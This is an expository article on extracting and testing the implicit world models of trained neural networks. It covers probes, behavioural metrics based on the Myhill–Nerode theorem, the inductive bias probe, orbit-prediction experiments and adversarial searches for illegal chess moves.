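# Extracting the implicit world model from a trained neural network

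## What it means to extract a world model from a trained network

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on examples. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks that learn mainly by next-token prediction. A token is one item from a fixed vocabulary, such as a fragment of a word or a move in a game. Given the beginning of a sequence, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Nobody gives the network a description of whatever produced the sequences. But a chess transcript comes from a board, and a list of driving directions from a street map, and a network that continues such sequences well may have come to track the board or the map. If so, it has an implicit world model, which is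 a model present in its behaviour or its internals that nobody built in as a separate part. Extracting that model means constructing it from the trained network in a form that a person can read and check.

"World model" also has an older use in AI. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) divided a game-playing agent into a large network that learned to model the game's environment and a small controller that learned to act with the large network's help. The designers of such a system decide where the model sits and what it predicts. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls these models explicit, because a user can query their transition model directly and run it forward. An implicit world model has no separate function to query, so it has to be extracted. The term is still used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it applied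 to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

World models also differ in how much they contain. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a spectrum that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, using models of the solar system as the example. The weakest is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map of the planets, which a user can use to work out which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. That requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts. Only a full gravitational simulator can answer questions such as what Earth's orbit would be if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

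For most work on extraction, it is enough to define a world model as a set of states together with a state map φ that assigns each input history to one of them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. Where dynamics matter, the world model also includes a transition rule, which gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, for each state and action. Some authors always require a transition rule. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error, since that is what an agent can plan with. Where a history leaves the true state uncertain, the model's states can themselves be probability distributions over the possible true states, known as belief states.

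### A walker on a line

Vafa and colleagues use a toy world small enough to write out in full. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The vocabulary has three tokens. R moves the walker one step right, L moves it one step left, and "stay" leaves it in place. L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 5.

| History | Position | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | stay, R |
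| R | 2 | L, stay, R |
| R, R, L | 2 | L, stay, R |
| R, R, stay, R | 4 | L, stay, R |
| R, R, R, R | 5 | L, stay |

The states are the five positions. Because illegal moves never occur in the data, the state map is a plain count:

φ(history) = 1 + (number of R tokens) − (number of L tokens)

The transition rule adds one for R, subtracts one for L and does nothing for "stay". Many histories lead to the same state, as the second and third rows show, and the same continuations are possible after each of them.

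This world is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols. A complete automaton for the walker needs a sixth state, a dead end for any sequence that breaks the rules. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next tokens, so distinguishing them takes two steps. Among these positions, the sequence L, L is illegal only from 2, and R, R is illegal only from 4.

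The training sequences are 100 tokens long, and each token is chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones. A perfect predictor would therefore give probability 1/2 to each of the two legal tokens at either end of the line, and 1/3 to each of the three tokens anywhere else. To do this after every history, its output must depend on whether the count has just reached 1 or 5. Memorising the walks would not work, because there are more than 10⁴³ legal 100-token walks and the training set of 10 million tokens holds only about 100,000. Some form of counting would work. We cannot tell from a network's training score alone whether it counts, or whether it counts correctly in all cases.

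### Looking inside a network

While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. If the walker network tracks the position, its activations must contain that position in some form, but none of them is labeled.

The usual way to find it is with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. One would run the network on several thousand histories, record the activations, and fit a linear function that predicts the position from them. High accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe on a language model can score well by memorising word identities. The standard safeguard is a control task, in which the experimenter gives each word type a random label. If a probe fits the random labels as well as the real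 ones, its accuracy is little evidence about the network.

A network may also carry information that it never uses. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information by changing activations in the middle of a run. If the probe reads position 3, the experimenter alters the activations until the probe reads 5, then lets the network finish. If the probability of R then falls to nearly zero, the network was using that representation of position, or something closely linked to it.

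Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a small dataset for a new task. For example, one could label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune the walker network on a hundred labelled histories, and test whether it gives the same label to other histories that end at the same position.

### A definition in terms of internals

Researchers had used probes and interventions for years before anyone said precisely what these methods would have to show for a network to have a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition. It concerns how the network computes its output, so accuracy alone does not satisfy it.

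The network is a function f from a space of inputs X to a space of outputs Y. An observation function α maps the world W to inputs. In the paper's example of a robot vacuum cleaner, W is a living room, α is the camera, X contains the images, and Y contains the motor commands. Cutting the network in the middle gives two parts. The first, f₁, maps inputs to a space of activations Z, and the second, f₂, maps those activations to outputs.

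The world model M is a simplified image of the world, in this case the robot's place on a floor plan. One can reach it from the world by two routes. The short one is a modelling function, here written μ, that goes straight from W to M, as when a person looks around the room and marks the robot's place on the plan. The long route goes through the network: the camera observes the room, the first part of the network processes the image, and a readout function g takes the resulting activations to a point of M. The activations contain the world model if the two routes always end at the same point:

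μ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the function on the right applies first. The state map φ corresponds to the stretch g ∘ f₁, from input history to state. For real networks, Li and colleagues accept a good approximation in place of strict equality, and they allow that a network may combine a world model with assorted heuristics.

As it stands, the equation is too easy to satisfy. For any function g on the activations, we can define μ as the right-hand side, and the network then "contains" the result. If g is very complicated, the readout may also be doing the computation that the experimenter credits to the network. Li and colleagues therefore require g and μ to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. The class for g might be linear functions, the values of single neurons, or very small networks. The class for μ is often just the functions that a person can describe in reasonably understandable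 terms, which they admit is vague.

Three further conditions deal with the trivial cases that remain. A world model counts as learned only if no comparably simple function computes it directly from the input. The walker's position fails this condition. If each token enters the network as a vector with a single 1 marking which token it is, the count that gives the position is a linear function of the input, up to a constant. A linear probe that finds the position in the activations has therefore found a sum that was already available in the input. If the rules instead allowed L at position 1 and left the walker in place, the effect of a token would depend on what came before it, and no linear function of the tokens would give the position.

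Li and colleagues give more serious examples. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography and of social relations, so the linear maps of the world found inside language models may not be learned in this sense. Similarly, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct an n-dimensional dynamical system (Takens's theorem), so a network that appears to have recovered the hidden system may only have stored those readings. "Comparably simple" is hard to judge when the input and activation spaces differ greatly in size, so Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function in such cases and checking whether the same kind of readout still succeeds.

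A world model is emergent if no simple function can compute it from the network's output. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training. A network trained to label the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment, but that representation is not emergent because the label can be read from the output. In the walker network, the output probabilities, if perfect, reveal only whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The full position is therefore emergent, while a cruder model with just those three states is not.

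Causality is the most important condition for extraction, because the readout g may pick out a pattern in one part of the activations while f₂ uses another part. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if the state alone determines the network's output, so that some function from M to Y can replace f₂ after the readout. The walker's world model can be causally complete because the position fixes all three probabilities. For larger systems, they accept a state that determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one, although the neuron could not determine which character came next.

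This condition excludes cases that a probe alone would not. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games and fitted linear probes for the positions of the pieces. In most of the networks, the board that the probe extracted had no causal role in predicting the next token.

Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have only local world models, which hold for part of the possible inputs. Their conditions require a representation of the current state but not of the effects of actions, so a network can meet every condition without the analyst learning anything about a transition rule.

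### Definitions in terms of behaviour

Other definitions use only the network's outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds that are finite automata. They say that a network recovers the automaton if, after any valid history, it can generate exactly the valid continuations. They prove that this is equivalent to giving positive probability to every valid next token and to no invalid one. In practice, networks give at least a tiny probability to every token, so the definition needs a threshold below which a token counts as excluded.

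Balogh and Jelasity set a weaker requirement. They represent the world by the set of valid continuations of each sequence, and call a network sound if the continuation it picks is always in the set. One reason for the weaker requirement is that soundness is possible, whereas a 1967 result shows that no learner can in general recover a language exactly from sample sentences, even when a finite automaton generates it. Soundness can also be easy to achieve. A network that answered "stay" to every history of the walker would be sound without using the walker's position.

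Li and colleagues object to behavioural definitions on similar grounds. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up move sequences in a table, and they see little point in saying that the table has a model of the game. On the behavioural side, Vafa and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that internals can mislead too, because what one finds in the activations may not reflect how the network behaves on new data. Both points seem right, and they matter for different uses. A model that reproduces a network's answers is enough to predict them, but changing or repairing the network requires knowing the states it computes with.

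Under another definition, from *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), a network has learned a world model when its representation approximately recovers the hidden variables assumed to generate its data. This definition suits experiments in which the researcher generated the data, but it is harder to apply to internet text, because nobody can list the hidden variables behind it.

### Testing and extraction

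All of these definitions can be used either to test a network for a world model or to extract one from it. In testing, the analyst writes down a candidate world model beforehand and scores the network against it. Extraction starts from the network and produces the world model as its result. Using a linear probe to find the walker's position is testing, even if the probe reads activations deep inside the network, because somebody first had to label the histories with positions. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction when they observe that research on network internals either assumes the state space, as with probes, or finds it by unsupervised learning. The common tool for finding it is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

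An extracted model answers to the network, mistakes included. Suppose a walker network has run positions 3 and 4 together. A correct extraction would return a machine with four states, and it would be a poor description of the line and a good one of the network. (Richens and colleagues aim at something else, the true dynamics of the environment, which they show a sufficiently competent agent's choices must reveal. Under a changed assumption the same procedure returns the agent's own model.)

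Some methods return only a state map, which gives the network's state after any history. For the walker, the map would group histories by position. Other methods return a transition rule. The procedure of Richens and colleagues produces a table of probabilities for moving between states under each action. It uses only the agent's choices, so it works even when the weights are secret. The output can also be a program, which for the walker would be a few lines of code that keep a counter between 1 and 5. Where the states are continuous quantities, the natural result is a law, meaning a short formula such as Newton's for the gravitational force between two masses. Each form leaves something out. For example, a state map alone does not predict the next state, and a formula for a force does not show where in the network the force is computed.

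Work on testing led to an explicit call for such methods. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to new tasks. Their test compared a network's inductive bias, the kinds of function it tends to fit when limited data leave the answer open, with a given world model. On planetary orbits and the board game Othello, the networks predicted well but did not generalise in line with the true states. The test left open what they were generalising from. Vafa and colleagues tried one alternative by hand, a coarser model that lumps together all states with the same legal next tokens, and found signs that the networks tended to generalise from it. But they had to guess this model too. They listed the need to supply candidate models as a limitation for anyone searching for the exact representation a network uses, and called for future work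 to prioritise methods for "automatically constructing the world model implicit in the foundation model's behavior".

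## How to test a network against a world model chosen in advance

The simplest way to test a network against a candidate model is to check whether its top-ranked next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that this check can be badly misleading. In their example, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A network that gives each column probability 1/7 at every turn has no information about the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99 per cent of board states. Next-token predictions guarantee that a network has recovered the candidate automaton only if they are exactly right, and a network whose predictions are nearly right may still be far from recovering it.

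Stronger tests look at longer continuations, how the network learns new tasks, or its replies to an opponent trying to make it fail. They all still need a candidate world model, but they use it at different steps.

### Comparing the continuations of two histories

The 2024 paper builds its metrics on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s that defines states by what can follow them. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if no continuation tells them apart:

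s₁x is valid exactly when s₂x is valid, for every continuation x

A finite automaton can recognise a language only if the language's histories fall into finitely many such groups, and the smallest automaton that recognises it has one state per group. The walker's histories "R, R" and "R, R, R" belong to different groups, because "R, R" can follow only the shorter one.

The Myhill–Nerode boundary between states q₁ and q₂ is the set of continuations that are valid from q₁ but invalid from q₂, excluding any with a shorter prefix that already separates the two states. For positions 3 and 4, the boundary contains "R, R" but not "R, R, L", because "R, R" already separates them.

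A network also has a boundary between any two histories. To find it, the analyst counts a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its tokens in turn a probability above a threshold ε. Vafa and colleagues compare this boundary with the true one in three scores:

- Compression precision uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so a pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 if any continuation separates them.
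- Distinction precision uses pairs that lead to different states. It is the share of the network's boundary that also separates the two states in the candidate model.
- Distinction recall uses the same pairs as distinction precision. It is the share of the true boundary that the network reproduces.

A walker network that accepted every token after every history would have perfect compression and a distinction recall of zero. A network that accepted different continuations after R and after R, R, L would fail the compression test for that pair, no matter how well it distinguished different positions.

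The analyst needs the candidate world model to draw the pairs of histories, because only its state map φ determines which histories share a state. The distinction scores also use the candidate to list the true boundary. The analyst can find the continuations that a network accepts after one history and rejects after another without using the candidate.

Complete boundaries are too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one history and checked each continuation after the second history. A pair of histories fails the compression test if any sample separates them, so the reported score is an upper bound. For one network trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, compression precision fell from 0.14 with 10 samples to 0.10 with 30.

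The taxi networks also show how much depends on the length of the continuations. Nearly all of their next turns were legal. A network trained on random walks through the streets scored 1.00 on compression when the comparison stopped after one token, and 0.50 when it used full continuations. (Its distinction scores were almost perfect, so it told different places apart but often failed to recognise the same place when it arrived by another route.)

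Vafa and colleagues tested two networks from earlier research on Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression precision, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. The older tests, based on next tokens and probes, had shown little difference between the two networks.

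The 0.01 threshold could account for some of that gap. Strong players avoid many legal moves, and a network trained on their games may give those moves a probability below 0.01, in which case the metric counts them as illegal. Balogh and Jelasity similarly argue that training on good chess games gives a network no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones. They also object that the threshold is ad hoc.

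Vafa and colleagues did vary the threshold ε. At ε = 0.10, the random-walk taxi network had a distinction recall of 1.00 but a compression precision of 0.16. At ε = 10⁻⁶, compression precision rose to 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. No setting they tried made the network look coherent on all three scores, and neither did two other rules for accepting tokens. They also ran an Othello test that needs no threshold, in which they replaced the network's move with a random legal one, with a fixed probability at each turn, and let it play on. When that probability was 1 per cent, the championship network finished 66 per cent of games without an illegal move, and at 10 per cent it finished 5 per cent. The synthetic-game network stayed at 97 per cent or above at every rate. So the championship network does lose track of the board in unfamiliar positions, although its score of 0.00 probably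 exaggerates how badly.

The metrics can also be applied to language models whose probabilities aren't public. Vafa and colleagues gave several models statements about how three people were seated, then asked whether a further statement could be true. The state in this test is the set of seating arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements allowed only one arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21, meaning that it usually made different judgements after two sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible.

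### The inductive bias probe

The metrics above test the network without further training. But people use foundation models mostly by adapting them, and a member of the 2025 team, quoted in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, argued that such a model should "have a world model to adapt to any possible task". The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues therefore tests what the network learns when it is fitted to small datasets. If it has already learned the states of the candidate world model, the functions it fits should tend to be functions of those states.

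For a candidate with finitely many states, the procedure is:

1. Give every state of the candidate a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Sample 100 histories and attach to each the label of its state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on those 100 examples.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
5. Repeat with new labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, then compare their predictions on pairs of histories.

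The analyst uses the candidate world model to produce the labels in steps 1 and 2, and again in step 5 to sort the pairs into those that share a state and those that do not. The probe does not measure accuracy, because 100 examples may leave some states without a label, and any label for those states would be consistent with the candidate.

Write m̂_D(x) for the prediction that a copy fine-tuned on dataset D makes for history x. The probe has two scores, one for respecting states (R-IB) and one for distinguishing them (D-IB):

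R-IB = P( m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

We take the probabilities over datasets and pairs of histories. As an invented example, suppose we test a walker network on four histories, two ending at position 2 and two at position 3. Each of the four rows represents a copy of the network fine-tuned on a different way of labelling the two positions.

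| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | R (position 2) | R, R, L (position 2) | R, R (position 3) | R, stay, R (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two pairs of histories that end at the same position. Predictions match for seven of these eight pairs, all except the position-3 pair in the top row, so R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875. Each row also has four pairs that end at different positions. Predictions match for two of these pairs in the top row, none in the second row, and all four in each of the last two rows, for a total of 10 out of 16. D-IB is therefore 1 − 10/16, or 0.375.

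A perfect network would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because random labels coincide for half of all pairs of states. A network that always output 0 would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. (An appendix describes the scale the other way round, but the main table follows this one.) Rescaling D-IB to 2 × D-IB and R-IB to 2 × R-IB − 1 would have this effect, and would give the toy network 0.75 on both.

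A network that answered by tossing a coin would have a perfect D-IB, because its answers would match on half the pairs from different states. A high D-IB is therefore little evidence that a network has learned the world model unless its R-IB is also high.

The published results cover five kinds of network: RNNs, LSTMs, Transformers, and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2. Transformers, the usual design for language models, can look back at all earlier tokens directly. The other four read one token at a time and carry a running memory. "Lattice" is the walker's line of five positions. The untrained networks started from random weights and went through the same fine-tuning.

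| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN, pre-trained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
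| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, pre-trained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pre-trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Every pre-trained network's top prediction was always legal on the lattice and was legal more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello. On the lattice, pre-training raised R-IB for all five designs, but the transformer still scored well below the LSTM. The scores were high on lines with very few positions and fell as the number of positions grew.

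The rows for the untrained transformer make the Othello results harder to interpret. Pre-training on 20 million games taught the transformer something useful about the board, but its R-IB stayed the same and its D-IB fell. When Vafa and colleagues trained both versions to predict which player had more tiles on the board, the pre-trained transformer reached 96 per cent accuracy and the untrained one 75 per cent.

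They argue that networks with better probe scores also transfer better to such tasks, citing strong correlations between transfer and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which summarizes the two scores. They report these correlations without signs. Recomputing them from the published figures for all ten networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks. These match the reported sizes to within 0.01 but are negative, so a higher ratio went with worse transfer. The main cause is the untrained RNN, whose scores look like guessing but whose D-IB of 0.99 gives it a ratio of about 23, five times the next highest. The correlations therefore do not support the claim that the probe predicts transfer.

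Anyone running the probe should also hold the settings fixed. With 10 fine-tuning examples instead of 100, the pre-trained transformer scored 0.86 and 0.36 on Othello, and with 500 examples it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The choice of test histories also matters, because in randomly sampled Othello games, two histories that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A network that only detected reorderings would therefore appear to respect the board. Vafa and colleagues avoided this by taking all their test histories from reorderings of the same ten-move opening, so that detecting a reordering no longer distinguished one board from another.

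### Continuous states and the orbit experiment

When states are continuous, almost no two histories share one exactly, and the analyst needs a measure of how similarly a network should treat them. The general version of the probe gets this from an oracle, a learner that receives the true state φ(x) in place of the history. The analyst also chooses a set G of admissible functions from states to outputs, for example linear ones. On each dataset D, the oracle picks the function in G that fits best:

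m*_D = the g in G that minimises the average loss between g(φ(x)) and y over the examples (x, y) in D

For each pair of histories, the analyst then measures how well the network's prediction for one can be worked out from its prediction for the other, across all the datasets:

Î(x, x′) = − min over h in H of E_D[ ℓ( h(m̂_D(x)), m̂_D(x′) ) ]

Here ℓ is a loss, such as squared error, and H is a set of simple functions that may translate one prediction into the other. In the orbit experiment, H contained only the identity function. Applying the same formula to the oracle gives I*(x, x′). The analyst groups the pairs by I* and averages Î within each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of average Î against I* follows the 45-degree line. With binary labels, finitely many states and no restriction on G, I* takes only two values, and the plot reduces to R-IB and D-IB.

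Vafa and colleagues used this version on a transformer with 109 million parameters (weights). They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. The trained network predicted the orbits of unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

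The candidate was Newtonian mechanics, with a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Each of 100 small datasets paired histories with a different linear function of that state. The fine-tuned copies were far from the 45-degree line. They often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. (Fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, the network also implied force laws that made no physical sense.)

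The results remained poor in two follow-up experiments, each designed to rule out a possible explanation for the failure. In one, the team pre-trained a new transformer on systems of just two bodies with comparable masses. In the other, the team showed the network two labelled points from every test orbit, so that quantities that stay constant along an orbit, such as mass, would be easier to infer.

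Outsiders cannot fine-tune the weights of commercial models, so the team put the examples in the prompt. It gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro orbits of 450 points, with the true force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor. The trial was small, using five solar systems and models from 2025, and it did not run the full probe.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

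Balogh and Jelasity wanted a test without a threshold. Their standard is soundness, which requires the network to choose a valid move after every valid sequence that can be continued. A single counterexample refutes soundness, so they search for one.

The search takes the form of a chess game. An attacking program plays White and always makes legal moves, the network plays Black, and the attack succeeds if Black breaks the rules. The strongest attack looks one move ahead. For each legal move a, it computes the highest probability that the network would then give to any illegal reply, and it plays the move for which that probability is greatest:

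a* = argmax over a in W(s) of [ max over b not in W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

Here W(s) is the set of legal moves after the sequence s, and M(b | sa) is the network's probability for b after s followed by a. Balogh and Jelasity compared this attack with weaker ones, such as playing random legal moves, playing the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and trying to make a probe misread the board.

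The test uses the candidate world model at every turn to list White's legal moves and to judge Black's. The candidate only has to specify which continuations are valid. The definition doesn't include a state map, and the world need not be a finite automaton. However, a failure shows only that the network broke a rule, not which states it confused, and the failure of every attack does not prove soundness.

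The 24 chess networks were transformers with 86 million parameters each. Balogh and Jelasity trained them on six collections of games, three of random games and three of games by human players or chess engines, with four objectives. The objectives used either the move actually played or all the legal moves, each with or without a board probe trained alongside the network.

None of the 24 networks was sound. Each was tested in 1,000 games that started from ten-move openings in its own training data. The look-ahead attack won at least 97 per cent of these games against each of the twelve networks trained on random play. The most resistant networks were trained on 16 million human games with ordinary next-token prediction. One of them made legal moves 99.85 per cent of the time on ordinary test games but lost about 39 per cent of games to the attack.

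Even that resistance depended on familiar positions. The attack succeeded 67 per cent of the time when games began with 20 random legal moves, 79 per cent with 40 and 86 per cent with 60, counting both players' moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on good games makes moves that lead back towards positions like those in its training data.

Not every success means that the network tracked the board incorrectly, because Black also loses by predicting that the game has ended when it has not. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, these false endings accounted for 50 per cent of games and illegal moves for 45 per cent. In most other cases, illegal moves were the main cause. Many networks also became unreliable after move 150, the longest game length in training, which suggests that the rules they learned depended on the length of the sequence. Another 24 networks,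 built with the LLaMA transformer design, were no sounder.

The success rate depended heavily on the choice of attack. Playing the move to which the network gives the lowest probability, a method from Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper, did about as well as random play. Against the same network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for random moves and 97 per cent for the look-ahead attack. This weakens the 2024 paper's reassuring finding that the synthetic-game Othello network withstood unlikely moves, because the paper did not test that network against an attack that searched for its errors.

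### Why the tests can disagree

In Othello, one network scored almost perfectly on the 2024 metrics, while every network examined with the 2025 probe showed weak bias towards the board. These were different networks, which may explain part of the gap. But even within the 2025 experiments, transformers that almost always chose legal moves scored poorly on the probe, although both measurements used the same true board.

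Suppose, for example, that a walker network keeps separate counts of R tokens and L tokens and subtracts one from the other only when it computes the next-token probabilities. Its output could be perfect, in which case it would be sound and score 1 on all three of the 2024 metrics. But if we fine-tune a copy on a hundred labelled histories, the copy might fit the labels using the count of R tokens alone, which is 1 for the history R and 2 for R, R, L. It could then give these histories different labels although both end at position 2, and R-IB would fall.

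Conversely, a network might represent the exact position internally but occasionally make a mistake when using it to predict the next token. An adversary could find such a mistake, so the network would be unsound. But it could still treat all histories that lead to the same position alike when fine-tuned on a new task.

Among tests on generated sequences, the legality rates in chess are averages over ordinary games, while the attacks look for the worst case. A network that gets one move in a thousand wrong does well on average but loses to an opponent who can steer the game towards that move. The average matters more for predicting typical output. Neither figure is much help in predicting how the network will generalise if it is fine-tuned for another task.

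### A reply to the orbit result

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues reply to Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiment. They accept that the network failed to learn Newtonian mechanics and attribute the failure to how it was built and trained.

Liu and colleagues first examine how the network converts positions into tokens. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were unrelated at the start of training. Liu and colleagues took the published network and looked for a linear direction in these vectors that matched the true coordinate. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that the network could not compute distances or forces without a good map of space. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the network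 predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must have handled space well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up over a long prediction. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. When a network received two, a linear probe could recover the gravitational force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could recover the parameters of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately.

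This rebuttal is incomplete. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not run the inductive bias probe, so we do not know whether their Newtonian network would generalise from forces when it learned a new task. They also simplified the problem by having all the planets orbit a sun of the same mass, which makes two successive positions enough to determine the next. In the original data the sun's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to determine how strongly the sun pulled.

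Their result changes how to interpret the original failure, because a network can fail a test for Newton's model and still contain an orderly description of orbits, in this case one that predicts better. Liu and colleagues note that using a probe requires knowing in advance what to look for, and here they had Kepler's model to try.

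## Why a candidate is needed and what a failed test leaves unknown

For most networks, nobody has a second candidate as readily available as Kepler's ellipses. The tests do not supply one, because a network's outputs are different from a world model.

### The argument

A network returns only outputs, and nothing in a list of outputs marks two histories as belonging to the same state.

A world model, by contrast, groups histories into states. Vafa and colleagues describe this mismatch as the basic difficulty in comparing the two.

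Any score that compares histories by state needs φ to group them first. R-IB, for example, is an average over pairs of histories in the same state, so it is undefined without φ. Changing φ can also change whether the same observation counts as a failure or a success. A perfect walker network gives identical next-token probabilities after R and after R, R. If the candidate's states are the five positions, these histories are in different states and the probabilities fail to distinguish them. If the candidate has only three states (left end, right end and somewhere between), the histories share a state and their probabilities should be identical.

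Many groupings also fit the same finite behaviour. Suppose we record a perfect walker network's next-token probabilities after ten histories: two that end at position 1, five that end between the ends and three that end at position 5. A grouping fits if it never combines histories with different outputs. There are 2 ways to group the two histories, 52 ways to group the five and 5 ways to group the three, so 520 groupings fit. Requiring a transition rule eliminates some of them, but many remain. The five positions have such a rule, as do ten states that record the position and whether the number of tokens so far is odd or even, and a list in which every history is its own state.

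More data does not always narrow the choice. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model received transitions produced by random actions in a small simulated world and had to write a program for the world's rules. A program was accepted only if it reproduced the observed transitions. A 7-billion-parameter model recovered only 43 per cent of the behaviour in the test cases, because the random actions did not determine one subtle interaction between the rules. Increasing the transitions from 100 to 1,000 did not help, because the larger set contained essentially the same distinct examples.

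A failed test therefore rejects one candidate without ruling out the others. Low R-IB suggests that the network splits the candidate's states, and low D-IB suggests that it merges them. But there are many ways to split or merge a set of Othello boards, and neither score shows which one the network uses. The test may also have failed because of the analyst's other choices, such as the number of fine-tuning examples or the functions allowed to the oracle.

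### Measures without a candidate

We could define equivalence classes from the network alone, without a candidate, by applying the Myhill–Nerode idea and putting two histories in one class if the network accepts the same continuations after both. The classes would then depend on the threshold for "accepts" and the maximum length of the continuations. In the taxi experiments, changing the threshold changed how often two routes to the same place counted as equivalent. On the walker's line, one-token continuations give three classes and two-token continuations give the correct five. On a line of 100 positions, two-token continuations would again give five classes, and one of them would contain 96 positions.

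Comparing probabilities directly would avoid the threshold, but the analyst has to decide how close two probabilities must be. If they must be exactly equal, almost every history of a real network will form its own class. With a tolerance of 0.05, matching may not define classes. If the network gives R a probability of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38 after three histories, the middle history matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. The analyst then needs a clustering rule. The resulting classes may be a good extracted world model, but they depend on the threshold, the length and the rule.

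One might try to avoid proposing a candidate by finding the shortest description that reproduces the network's outputs and calling that the world model. But length depends on the language of the description. The walker's transition rule takes 15 table entries for five positions and 3,000 for a thousand, whereas a program with a counter is about equally short for both. A language with counters therefore favours a counting model, while a language of tables may favour a cruder model with fewer states. The analyst also has to decide how many errors to allow in a shorter description.

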